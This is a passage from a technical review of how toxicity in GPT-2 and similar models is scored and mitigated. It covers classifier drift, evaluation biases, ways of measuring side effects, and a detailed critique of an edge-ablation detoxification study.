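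A classifier fine-tuned to detect implicit toxicity gives better evidence. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) used one, ToxiGen-RoBERTa, to rescore the output of Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. DPO lowered the toxicity probability from 0.563 to 0.406, and the paper's own method, which uses estimates of each training example's influence, lowered it to 0.230. Methods that reduce open abuse can therefore also reduce scores for implicit toxicity. However, the ToxiGen-RoBERTa scores may partly reflect open insults, so these figures don't show how much of the subtler material disappeared.

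### Scores that change over time

In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all of RealToxicityPrompts with a newer version of Perspective. The text was unchanged, but the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 46%, from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way.

Many of the changes corrected obvious mistakes. The score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" dropped from 0.84 to 0.11. Prompts containing "black" or "white" were prominent among those that became non-toxic, which suggests that Jigsaw had reduced the bias on identity terms. The changes also made older results harder to use, because the published labels still divide prompts into toxic and non-toxic by their old scores. Pozzobon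 and colleagues found that combining old prompt labels with new continuation scores makes models look less toxic than they would if both came from the same version.

The HELM benchmark was only about six months old when researchers rescored it. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 of its 37 models, which was enough to change 24 positions in the ranking. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th to 23rd place when its share fell from 0.107 to 0.090. Many models had similar scores, so small changes moved them a long way, though the least toxic models hardly moved.

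The effect on detoxification methods was larger. The developers of UDDIA, which adjusts GPT-2's output during generation, had copied the scores for competing methods from an older paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's continuations a few months after publication, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, a relative drop of 29% with no new intervention. The competing methods' scores also fell, and UDDIA compared less favorably with them than it had in the original paper.

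Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their continuations with the date of scoring, so that others can rescore them. For a benchmark that keeps adding models, they suggest rescoring a fixed set of control texts each time, because a change in those scores would show that the classifier has changed.

### The closure of Perspective

Perspective will be unavailable after December 31, 2026, so nobody will be able to check a published Perspective score or put a new intervention on the same scale. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

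Hartmann and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models. To preserve some of what Perspective provided, they are releasing its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. The release contains identifiers and scores but not the texts. Developers of a new classifier can use it to see how far their scores differ from Perspective's. It can't provide Perspective scores for new text from an edited GPT-2, and they recommend it only for historical comparison.

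The paper proposes ten requirements for a successor, five technical and five about governance. Among other things, the maintainers should give every version a permanent citation, state exactly what the tool measures, and base scores on how much people agree instead of on the model's confidence. The tool should also be open-source and independent of the systems it evaluates, with funding from several institutions so that it can continue if one withdraws. The paper also asks Jigsaw to release its old models and annotation guidelines, and calls on three academic associations to set up a permanent working group. As a position paper, it tests none of these proposals, and it names funding as an unsolved problem.

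### When the intervention and the scorer share data

The definition of toxicity used to target an intervention often comes from the same source as the scorer's. To find a toxic direction in GPT-2 Medium, Lee and colleagues used Jigsaw's public comments to train a linear probe, a simple classifier of the model's internal activity. Detoxify was also trained on datasets from Jigsaw's public competitions, according to Hartmann and colleagues (2026). DExperts used helper models trained on Jigsaw comments, and its output was then scored with Perspective.

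The probe and the scorer may share mistakes, which would make an intervention look more effective than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scorer flags 100 continuations, of which 70 contain insults and 30 are harmless but mention a minority. A probe with the same bias yields a direction that combines insults with minority identities. If subtracting that direction removes 35 of the insults and all 30 harmless mentions, the number of flagged continuations falls by 65%, but the number of insults falls by only 50%. The 15-point difference arises because the scorer counts the loss of harmless mentions as success. Testing on held-out Jigsaw comments wouldn't reveal this, because their labels contain the same bias.

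It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which Perspective labelled training data and then scored the models trained on it, but they acknowledge that their evidence for it is qualitative. The correlations that Welbl and colleagues measured between human ratings and automatic scores provide a rough test. These are Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 when two sets of scores put the texts in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

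| Intervention | What guided it | Correlation with Perspective | Correlation with BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Strictest training-text filter | Perspective | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Choosing among continuations | BERT classifier | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| PPLM | Linear classifier trained on Jigsaw comments | 0.59 | 0.54 |

If the main problem were using the same classifier to guide an intervention and score its results, that classifier's correlation with human ratings should fall most when it does both. This happened with the training-text filter, where Perspective's correlation dropped much further than the BERT classifier's, but not when the BERT classifier chose the continuations. With PPLM, the closest of these methods to steering GPT-2 with a probe, Perspective's scores correlated with human ratings slightly better than they did for the original model. Each correlation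 comes from about 300 continuations, so differences of around 0.1 could be due to chance. These correlations are no reason to dismiss probe-based results, but those results could still be moderately exaggerated.

### Other ways to score

Scores from an open classifier with fixed weights don't change over time, but they can still be biased. Detoxify's documentation warns that it tends to score profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", and that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. Using two classifiers helps somewhat. *UniDetox* (2025) reports Detoxify scores and repeats the evaluation with Perspective, but agreement between these two is weaker evidence than it seems because both rely on Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. A second classifier trained on labels from another source, such as ToxiGen-RoBERTa, is a stricter check.

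Human ratings are the closest thing to a standard, and researchers use them both to validate automatic scores and to judge finished systems, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026). But raters also disagree with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.49 for the ratings of Welbl and colleagues' original model. Their instructions left it unclear whether satire, neutral reports of violence or quotations of abuse should count as toxic. The work can also affect the raters themselves, 62% of whom said at least once that it affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

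Small samples limit what human ratings can establish. With 100 continuations per group, Welbl and colleagues' standard errors after detoxification were 0.03 to 0.04, about as large as the average ratings themselves. A more efficient design uses human ratings to measure the classifier's errors. Raters label samples from both the original and the edited model, and the experimenter estimates a and b in the formula above separately for each model. The correction is then valid even if the intervention has changed the classifier's error rates.

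Researchers are also trying general-purpose language models as judges. An experimenter can give a judge a written definition of toxicity, for example to ask about implicit hate speech or exclude mere profanity. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) studies how well models can rate comments from a particular group's perspective, and its prompts add descriptions of five toxicity levels and then three worked examples. The prompt's wording is therefore part of the measurement method, and Hartmann and colleagues (2026) want researchers to publish the prompts and settings of any judge they use. If a company hosts the judge, it can change the model without notice, as Jigsaw did.

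Language models used as judges also make mistakes. Surana and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4o (2024) often misread hate speech expressed through metaphor. Current models may do better, but a suitable test is needed to show it. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), language models mark Jigsaw comments as toxic or safe with a single digit. Comparing those marks with Jigsaw's labels measures how well a judge reproduces the labels, so a judge that avoided the labels' bias against dialects or identity terms would score as less accurate.

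## How damage to general language ability is measured

A model that writes gibberish gets a low toxicity score, so researchers report at least one measure of side effects alongside the toxicity result. There is no standard measure. Some researchers calculate how well the edited model predicts ordinary text, while others rate the text it writes or give it questions to answer. The same edit can appear harmless on one of these measures and severely damaging on another.

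### Perplexity on ordinary text

The most common check is the model's loss or perplexity on mostly non-toxic text written by people. Li and colleagues used held-out OpenWebText, Lee and colleagues used WikiText-2, and Suau and colleagues used a fixed set of Wikipedia text. The test needs no judge and detects even slight shifts in the model's probabilities. Wikipedia is narrower and more formal than OpenWebText, so it is a weaker test of whether an edit has harmed dialogue, jokes or casual writing.

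Some papers report loss and others perplexity, but the two are easy to convert:

change in loss = ln(new perplexity / old perplexity)

When Li and colleagues cut 12 connections in GPT-2 Small, its loss on OpenWebText rose by 0.016 nats, from 4.264 to 4.280, which is a 1.6% rise in perplexity (from 71.1 to 72.2). When Lee and colleagues subtracted a toxic vector in GPT-2 Medium, its perplexity rose from 21.7 to about 23.5, which is 8%, or 0.08 nats. The second increase is five times the first in nats, but less than twice the first in perplexity points (1.8 and 1.1). The table converts these and three other results.

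| Study and intervention | As reported | Change in nats | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 12 connections cut | Loss +0.016 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| Suau and colleagues, DExperts on GPT-2 XL | Perplexity +1.48 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Lee and colleagues, toxic vector subtracted | Perplexity +1.8 | 0.08 | 8% |
| Suau and colleagues, neurons turned down in Mistral-7B | Perplexity +0.72 | 0.11 | 12% |
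| Welbl and colleagues, strictest training-text filter, least toxic documents | Loss +7% | 0.17 | 19% |

Comparing rises in perplexity points is misleading when the starting values differ. Mistral-7B, a newer model, starts at 6.24 and GPT-2 XL at 29.07, so Mistral-7B's smaller rise in points is a larger rise in nats. The smallest and largest versions of GPT-2 differ by about 0.47 nats on WikiText-2, so a rise of 0.08 nats is about a sixth of that gap. Converting to nats doesn't make the test texts equivalent, however, and the same edit might do more damage on one collection than on another.

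This kind of test is also a poor measure of how the model's own mistakes affect its later output. The model predicts each next token of a text that a person wrote, so one bad prediction doesn't affect the next. During generation, a badly chosen token becomes part of the input for every later prediction.

### Damage to a minority of texts

Loss on a test set is an average, so severe damage to a few texts barely changes it. If an edit raised the loss by 1 nat on 1.6% of OpenWebText and changed nothing else, the average would rise by 0.016 nats, the same increase as in Li and colleagues' experiment. Nothing suggests that their edit worked this way, but the average can't rule it out.

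Damage to rare kinds of text is the hardest to detect from an average. Welbl and colleagues report that African American English makes up 0.07% of the documents in C4, the web collection on which they trained their model. An edit that quadrupled perplexity on those documents alone would raise the average loss over C4 by about 0.001 nats.

The loss also averages over the tokens within each document, which can make it insensitive even when the experimenter tests the right texts. Welbl and colleagues illustrate this with filters that reject some of a model's output. If the filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε, then filtering can raise the loss on a document of n tokens by at most

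−(ln ε)/n nats per token

The filter can divide the probability of a whole document by at most 1/ε, and the loss spreads that reduction over all n tokens. If a filter rejects 99% of all texts about female actors, the loss on a 100-token document rises by at most 4.6/100, or about 0.05 nats, yet the model hardly ever writes about female actors any more. A large rise in loss on some group's texts is therefore good evidence of harm, but a filter can also do harm while raising the loss only slightly.

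### African American English and identity terms

The clearest evidence of uneven damage in GPT-2 comes from Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied four methods to GPT-2 Medium:

- further training on non-toxic comments;
- PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity during generation;
- GeDi, which combines GPT-2's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text;
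- filtering, which generates 10 continuations and keeps the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

All four methods relied on Jigsaw's labelled comments. For the test, Xu and colleagues took tweets in African American English and their equivalents in White-aligned English, and used Perspective to separate the toxic tweets from the non-toxic ones. They also collected 1,000 non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

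Perplexity rose most on the toxic tweets, as intended, but it also rose on the non-toxic ones. With PPLM, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets with identity terms (0.74 and 1.46 nats). The unmodified model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, and this ratio climbed to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues strengthened GeDi. In their main comparison, they had to set GeDi's strength to 0.3 instead of the usual 30, because the default produced nearly infinite perplexities.

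Crowdworkers then compared continuations from the detoxified models with continuations from the original, using 50 prompts in each dialect. The detoxified models produced less toxic text, but its quality was consistently lower after prompts in African American English, especially in how well it stayed on topic. Filtering leaves the model's perplexity unchanged because it acts only on finished continuations, but the crowdworkers still rated the filtered output as less fluent than the original model's.

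Part of the general rise in perplexity probably comes from training on comments and testing on tweets. Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between groups to bias in toxicity labels against dialect and identity terms. This is plausible, but they left training on corrected labels to future work. Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern after filtering training text. Before filtering, their model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group in the test, yet filtering damaged those predictions most. A model's existing weakness on a group's texts therefore can't fully explain the uneven damage.

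None of the four methods edits only a few chosen components, so these effects may be larger or smaller with narrower interventions. But the same risk applies to any intervention that uses Jigsaw's labels to find a toxic direction or toxic neurons. Perplexity on Wikipedia would detect it poorly because encyclopedia articles contain hardly any dialect.

### Ordinary text after toxic text

An edit can also damage language ability only in certain contexts, so Li and colleagues measured loss on web text that followed a toxic passage. The original model's loss on this text was 4.617 nats, compared with 4.264 without the toxic passage.

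One of their baselines shows why the test is worth running. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to predict toxic posts badly and web text well. Its loss on clean OpenWebText was 4.240, slightly better than the original model's, so the usual measure showed no side effects. But its loss on ordinary text that followed a toxic passage was 7.402. Its perplexity there was 16 times the original's, which made the model close to useless on such text. Cutting 12 connections instead gave a loss of 4.623 on the same test, almost the same as the original's.

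This is probably the most informative easy-to-run test for a toxicity edit, but it covers only one trigger. A model could pass it and still fail after a tweet in dialect or a harmless mention of a minority.

### Perplexity of the model's own output

In many papers, "perplexity" measures how well another model, usually GPT-2 XL, predicts continuations written by the edited model. *KEST* (2023), a paper on controlling generated text, calls this "Output PPL" and uses "Model PPL" for the edited model's own perplexity on a test set. The two numbers are not comparable, and they can move in opposite directions.

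Output perplexity detects broken grammar and random words, which a test on human text may miss. But any predictable text scores well, including endless repetition. *From One to Many* (2024), a study of detoxification across languages, therefore treats low perplexity as a bad sign when diversity falls with it. *DExperts* (2021) and many later papers report diversity separately, as the number of distinct word sequences relative to the length of the text.

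Output perplexity can also penalise successful detoxification. After a prompt that leads up to a swear word, GPT-2 XL gives that word a high probability, so a polite continuation scores worse. *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022) reports a method with output perplexity 109% higher than that of DExperts, yet human raters judged its fluency to be comparable or better. The paper calls some increase inevitable when a method avoids toxic continuations, but it also attributes much of the increase to incoherent text after toxic prompts. A high output perplexity is therefore hard to interpret without reading the continuations. Goyal and colleagues chose not to use it on the challenge subset because the prompts there are so unusual.

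### Word overlap with Wikipedia

Lee and colleagues added a test based on generated text. They gave the model 2,000 Wikipedia sentences as prompts and compared each continuation with the real one. Precision is the share of generated tokens that occur in the real continuation, recall is the share of real tokens that occur in the generated one, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

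F1 would fall sharply if the model began to repeat one token or write about something else, but it is otherwise a coarse measure. The original GPT-2 Medium scored only 0.193 because a sentence has many reasonable continuations, and common words like "the" and "of" probably supply much of the overlap. Scrambling the words in a continuation would not change its score. After Lee and colleagues' interventions, F1 stayed between 0.192 and 0.193, while perplexity rose by 7% to 9%.

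The stable F1 still matters in their study because F1 was the only measure of side effects that was free to vary. They chose the strength of each subtraction to give roughly the same perplexity as their DPO model.

### Question answering

A model can predict text well on average and still lose particular knowledge or skills. To check for this, researchers test the model on standard question sets without giving it any worked examples ("zero-shot"). Suau and colleagues used five sets, covering physical and social common sense, trivia, common misconceptions, and choosing a sensible ending for a passage.

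These tests can show differences between interventions that result in similar perplexity. Suau and colleagues reduced toxicity in Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, either by silencing selected neurons completely or by only turning them down. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 5.98 to almost the same level with both methods (7.92 and 7.96), but average accuracy fell from 0.531 to 0.489 with silencing and to 0.529 with turning down.

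The average again hides differences between tests. When Suau and colleagues turned down neurons in Falcon-7B, another model of that size, average accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, but the trivia score fell by 15.5 points and the score on common misconceptions rose by 5.4. Some of the trivia loss was due to marking, because the test accepts only an exact match ("Baltimore") and the edited model tended to answer in full sentences ("The Orioles come from Baltimore"). When they also accepted longer answers that contained the original model's answer, the drop shrank to about 9 points.

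The main problem with using benchmarks on GPT-2 is that its scores have little room to fall. Even the XL version answers only 6% of the trivia questions and picks the right ending for 40% of passages, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Goyal and colleagues found that nearly everything GPT-2 Small wrote was incoherent at a steering strength of 1.5 or more, yet its scores on seven benchmarks had barely changed at a strength of 2.5. They conclude that steering left the model's knowledge intact and disrupted only its choice of replacement words. GPT-2 Small may also have had too little measurable knowledge for the benchmarks to detect a loss. In either case, stable benchmark scores don't mean that the model can still write coherently.

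### Fluency rated by a language model

Goyal and colleagues measured fluency by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rate 250 continuations as incoherent (0), somewhat incoherent (1) or coherent (2). Krippendorff's alpha over three runs was 0.77, so its ratings were fairly consistent, but this does not show that they agree with those of human readers. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) gave the same model all 25 continuations of a prompt together and asked for marks from 1 to 5, which meant the model could also detect when the continuations were similar in content.

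Such ratings detected the collapse in GPT-2 Small's writing that the benchmarks missed, but they are coarse and don't show whether fluent text is still what the original model would have written. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) looked for this kind of change in three newer models. For a third to a half of the pairs of behaviours it tested, steering one behaviour significantly changed the other, often by making answers shorter or longer and more elaborate. A fluency score could miss these changes. Steering in random directions had almost no effect.

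### Comparing methods at different strengths

Nearly every intervention has a strength setting, such as the multiple of a vector to subtract or the number of neurons to silence. More strength usually means less toxicity and more damage, so a comparison at a single setting may reveal more about the settings than about the methods. Take two invented methods, each tested at three strengths on a model with a toxicity score of 0.45:

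| Strength | Method A: toxicity | Method A: added loss | Method B: toxicity | Method B: added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

B removes more toxicity and does less damage at medium strength, and A does both at high strength. Neither is clearly better at low strength, where B removes more toxicity but does more damage.

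One remedy is to match the methods on side effects and then compare their toxicity, as Lee and colleagues did with perplexity. Suau and colleagues instead reported, for each method with adjustable settings, the lowest toxicity it reached while raising perplexity by less than 2 points. That limit is stricter for models that start with higher perplexity. It allows about 0.07 nats of damage to GPT-2 XL but 0.30 nats to MPT-30B, whose perplexity starts at 5.72.

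The choice of limit can also favour one method over another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured how strongly several methods could steer a model towards an emotion while keeping its text above a minimum quality. Raising the minimum from 75 to 90 out of 100 reduced the measured effect of two of the stronger methods by more than 90 percentage points, but did not reduce that of one weak method.

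Plotting every setting, with toxicity on one axis and damage on the other, is more informative. The Pareto front consists of the settings that no other setting beats on one measure without being worse on the other. In the invented example, it contains A at low strength, B at low and medium strength, and A at high strength. Readers can then choose a method based on how much damage they can tolerate. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) plotted such a trade-off for GPT-2 Large, using output perplexity to measure damage.

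A front depends on how damage is measured. If the measure were perplexity on Wikipedia, the two edits to Llama 2 would appear equally damaging, although their accuracy differs by four points. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, instead combined side effects on language quality, task performance and safety into one score. They compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two versions of Gemma 2, a 2024 model from Google. No method that steered internal activity had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects. However, they mostly tried to make the model express particular topics and styles rather than to remove toxicity. Both versions had also been trained to follow instructions, which GPT-2 was not, so prompting is a much weaker alternative for GPT-2.

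## Cutting connections between components

Targeted edge ablation cuts a few of the connections between GPT-2's components to reduce toxic text. An optimiser learns from examples which connections to cut, without changing the model's weights. Li and colleagues reported that 12 cuts in GPT-2 Small lowered the average toxicity score of its continuations by more than a quarter and hardly affected its loss on ordinary text. They presented these results at a workshop in 2023 and called them preliminary. The "circuit breakers" in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) are an unrelated method that fine-tunes a model to redirect its harmful internal representations.

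### GPT-2 Small as a graph

Li and colleagues represent the model as a graph with 158 nodes: the input, 144 attention heads, 12 MLPs and the output. An edge runs from one node to another if the second receives the first one's output. Because the residual stream is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, an edge joins every pair of nodes except heads in the same layer, which run in parallel.

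A head in layer i receives one edge from the input, 12(i − 1) from earlier heads and i − 1 from earlier MLPs. The MLP in layer i receives the same edges plus 12 more from the heads in its own layer, for a total of 13i.

| Recipient | Edges into each one | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 144 attention heads | 1 + 13(i − 1) | 10,440 |
| 12 MLPs | 13i | 1,014 |
| Output | 1 + 144 + 12 | 157 |
| All recipients | | 11,611 |

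Li and colleagues cut edges instead of whole nodes because one component often takes part in several unrelated computations. For example, a head might pass the hostile tone of a prompt to one MLP and the subject of the sentence to another. Removing the head would stop both signals, while cutting its edge to the first MLP would stop only the signal about tone.

Li and colleagues look for edges that are necessary for a behaviour. Most research on circuits, which are parts of the graph that carry out a particular task, instead looks for edges that are sufficient, meaning that the behaviour survives when the experimenter removes everything else. If two separate routes through the network can each produce an insult, either route is sufficient, but a successful cut has to interrupt both.

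### Learning which edges to cut

There are about 10⁴⁰ ways to choose 12 edges from 11,611, so nobody can test them all. Li and colleagues instead give every edge a weight w between 0 and 1 and let the recipient receive

w·v + (1 − w)·μ

Here v is the signal that the source actually produces and μ is a fixed replacement. At w = 1 the edge is intact, and at w = 0 it is cut. All the weights start at 1, and gradient descent adjusts them. The effect of a small change in w on the loss L is

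∂L/∂w = g · (v − μ)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the recipient's input. An edge therefore has a strong effect if its signal differs from the replacement in a direction that matters for the prediction.

The optimiser minimises

L(ordinary text) − α·L(toxic text) + λ(t)·R(w)

The ordinary text is 10,000 samples from OpenWebText. The toxic text is 4chan posts with Perspective scores above 0.9, though the paper doesn't report how many. α sets how much the loss on toxic text counts relative to the loss on ordinary text. At α = 0.2, a rise of 1 nat on toxic text offsets a rise of 0.2 nats on ordinary text.

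The last term is supposed to keep the number of cuts small, but the formula in the paper has the opposite effect. It gives R as the sum of all the weights w, and λ(t) as (t − 20)/10,000, where t measures how far training has progressed. Once t passes 20, λ is positive, so pushing the weights towards zero, which cuts edges, lowers the objective. The printed formula is probably a mistake. Li and colleagues describe a search that first finds cuts that work and then reduces their number. The sum of (1 − w) would fit that description much better, because the term would then encourage cuts at the beginning, while λ is negative, and penalise them later. A smaller experiment in the same paper uses the sum of √(1 − w), which does penalise cuts. A reward for cutting would also be unlikely to leave 11,599 of the 11,611 edges intact. This is an inference from the paper alone, and the code that Li and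 colleagues released should settle it.

When training ends, many weights could still lie between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues round them by cutting every edge whose w is at or below a threshold and fully restoring the rest. They set the threshold at 0.5 in the smaller experiment and give no value for GPT-2. The square root in the smaller experiment's penalty also discourages half-cut edges. Two half-cut edges add 2√0.5, or about 1.41, to the penalty, while one complete cut adds 1. With a plain sum, both options add the same amount, so the penalty itself does not push the weights towards 0 or 1.

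Once rounded, the mask can memorise very little of the toxic examples. Specifying which 12 edges to cut takes about 133 bits, roughly as much as 17 characters of text, and specifying 84 takes a little over 700 bits. This supports Li and colleagues' argument that a restricted edit is less likely to overfit than fine-tuning, although the restriction also limits how much the edit can achieve.

### Zero or average as the replacement

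The replacement μ can be zero ("zero ablation") or the source's average output over the training text ("mean ablation"). Li and colleagues trained one mask of each kind. The zero-ablation mask cut 12 edges and the mean-ablation mask cut 84.

The choice matters because zero may be a very unusual value for a component. Suppose one number in a head's output always lies between 8 and 10. Replacing it with either 9 or 0 removes what it conveyed about the current text, but 0 also gives the receiving component an input that never occurred in training.

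*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), by a team including Li, who was also first author on *Circuit Breaking*, studies this problem in detail. It distinguishes deletion, the loss of information about the current text, from spoofing, the insertion of misleading information. It proposes replacing a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. No other replacement that ignores the current text can do less damage, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. If replacing the output with zero or its mean does more damage than the best constant, the excess must come from spoofing.

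Li and Janson measured this excess in GPT-2 Small on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives something to John, and the model has to predict John's name. For the median head or MLP, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its mean. Spoofing therefore accounted for at least 88.9% of the damage from zeroing the median component, and at least 67% of the damage from using its mean.

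These figures are for whole components and a single grammatical task, so they may not apply to individual edges or to toxicity. They still make it harder to interpret the 12 edges as channels that carry toxicity, because zeroing those edges might lower toxicity scores by giving later components an unusual input. That possibility matters for the claim that the cuts disable a circuit, but hardly to someone who only wants less toxic text, provided that the side effects are small.

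The two masks aren't enough to determine which kind of ablation works better, because they differ in both the number of edges cut and the value of α (0.2 for zero ablation and 0.15 for mean ablation).

### The results

Li and colleagues compared the two ablated models with the original and three baselines that change the weights. Gradient ascent trains the model only to predict toxic posts badly. Joint fine-tuning minimises the first two terms of the objective above, with α = 0.2, and stops early to limit overfitting. Task arithmetic subtracts the weight changes produced by training the model on toxic text.

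In the table, losses are in nats, and toxicity scores are average Detoxify scores over continuations of toxic posts. "Predictable posts" are those on which the original model's loss was below 5, and "worst prompts" are those the original model continued with text scoring above 0.9.

| Model | Toxicity, all prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss, toxic posts | Loss, predictable posts | Loss, OpenWebText | Loss, OpenWebText after toxic text |
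|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.435 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.486 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.470 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 5.357 | 4.827 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 13.020 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 0.013 | 21.339 | 20.980 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

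Cutting 12 edges reduced the average toxicity score by 28%, from 0.453 to 0.328. (The paper's text gives the starting value as 0.458, a negligible difference.) Cutting 84 edges reduced it by 38%. The drops were larger on the worst prompts, at 40% and 53%, but this may be partly due to choosing prompts on which the original model did especially badly.

The cuts reduced toxicity moderately. The 12 cuts barely changed the loss on either OpenWebText test, and the 84 cuts lowered it on both.

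### Whether the cuts removed the behaviour

Cutting edges moderately reduced toxicity but did not remove it, and it is doubtful that either edit succeeded by Li and colleagues' definition, which requires the loss on toxic text to rise from below some threshold K to above it. With 12 edges cut, the loss rose from 4.954 to 5.027, so the edit meets the definition only if K lies between those numbers. The cutoff of 5 that they used to select the predictable posts does lie between them, but on those posts, which fit the definition best, the loss reached only 4.486. With 84 edges cut, the loss on toxic posts fell, so that edit fails for any K.

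The objective that the optimiser minimised gives an equally odd picture. Leaving out the penalty on cuts, its value on the held-out text in the table was

- 4.264 − 0.2 × 4.954 = 3.273 for the original model
- 4.280 − 0.2 × 5.027 = 3.275 with 12 edges cut

The edit therefore did not improve the objective it was meant to improve, at least on new text. The 84 cuts improved their version of the objective by 0.075, but only because the model became better at predicting ordinary text. Even so, both edits clearly made the model's text less toxic.

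These results may be compatible because the average loss can hide changes in the few toxic words. If one token in 20 were toxic and the entire rise of 0.073 nats after the 12 cuts came from those tokens, their loss would have risen by 1.46 nats, making them about a quarter as probable. That could easily change what the model writes. Measuring the loss on toxic words separately would test this explanation for both edits, but the paper reports only averages.

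The 84 cuts may have mainly adapted the model to OpenWebText. Choosing cuts that lower the loss on OpenWebText is a mild form of training on it, and the lower loss on held-out samples suggests that the model did adapt, although Li and colleagues argue that ablation is unlikely to increase a model's knowledge because it only removes information. OpenWebText contains a smaller share of toxic documents than GPT-2's original training text, so the model's output could have become less toxic just by becoming more like OpenWebText. Training another mask with α = 0, without any toxic examples, would show how much of the reduction in toxicity comes from this effect.

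The smaller experiment came much closer to complete removal. Li and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then used 30 examples of one digit, such as 3, to make it fail on that digit. They first merged the ten digits into five pairs, so that they couldn't succeed just by cutting every edge leading to an output for 3 alone. Cutting 400 of about 38,000 edges lowered accuracy on new 3s from nearly perfect to 21%, about the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%.

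This shows that a learned mask can remove a narrow, easily defined behaviour. Toxic language is broad and hard to define, and many of the words and grammatical patterns in toxic posts also occur in harmless text. The digit network's graph was also much finer, with an edge for every weight, so the optimiser could make more precise cuts.

### Comparison with the baselines

In Li and colleagues' table, the 12 cuts outperformed task arithmetic on four of the six measures of efficacy and specificity, although the paper claims they did so on all six. The cuts led to lower toxicity scores and less damage to ordinary text. Task arithmetic raised the loss on toxic posts more, by 0.403 nats compared with 0.073 for the cuts, and also did better on the predictable posts.

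Some of task arithmetic's larger rise in loss on toxic posts reflects general damage to the model, since its loss on OpenWebText also rose, by 0.163 nats. Subtracting each model's rise on OpenWebText from its rise on toxic posts leaves 0.240 nats for task arithmetic, 0.057 for the 12 cuts and 0.025 for the 84 cuts. Task arithmetic therefore had a larger effect specific to predicting toxic posts, although the cuts reduced the toxicity of the model's own writing more. Because the paper reports only one strength of task arithmetic, it is unclear whether a weaker or stronger version would have beaten the cuts on both measures.

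Joint fine-tuning is the stronger alternative. It cut the toxicity score to 0.009 and raised the loss on toxic posts to 11.817, high enough to count as success under any reasonable choice of K. But the model's predictions collapsed on ordinary text that followed a toxic passage.

That weakness also casts doubt on the toxicity score. Li and colleagues prompted the fine-tuned model only with toxic posts, the kind of text on which its predictions had broken down. Some of the continuations that produced the 0.009 score may have been incoherent rather than polite. In the extreme case, gradient ascent produced gibberish that had a similarly low toxicity score.

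The best argument for cutting edges is therefore that the model remains usable after someone writes something abusive. A gentler version of joint fine-tuning might do this too. The objective didn't train the model to predict ordinary text that follows toxic passages well, so an experimenter could add such text to the training set. Li and colleagues didn't try this, and they acknowledge that stronger baselines would make their results more convincing.

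### Limitations and missing controls

Li and colleagues list several other limitations. Replacing a signal with its average can still give the recipient an input unlike anything in training, and some researchers prefer to replace it with the signal from a randomly chosen text. Other ways to learn a mask also exist. A finer graph might allow more precise cuts, for example by splitting each head's input into the three parts that determine where it attends and what it copies. This would triple the number of edges into heads from 10,440 to 31,320, giving the optimiser more freedom and increasing the risk of overfitting.

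*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) identifies six choices that researchers make in any ablation of this kind, including the level of detail in the graph, the replacement value and the token positions. Earlier studies combined these choices in many ways. Li and colleagues report results for only two of these combinations, both using the same graph.

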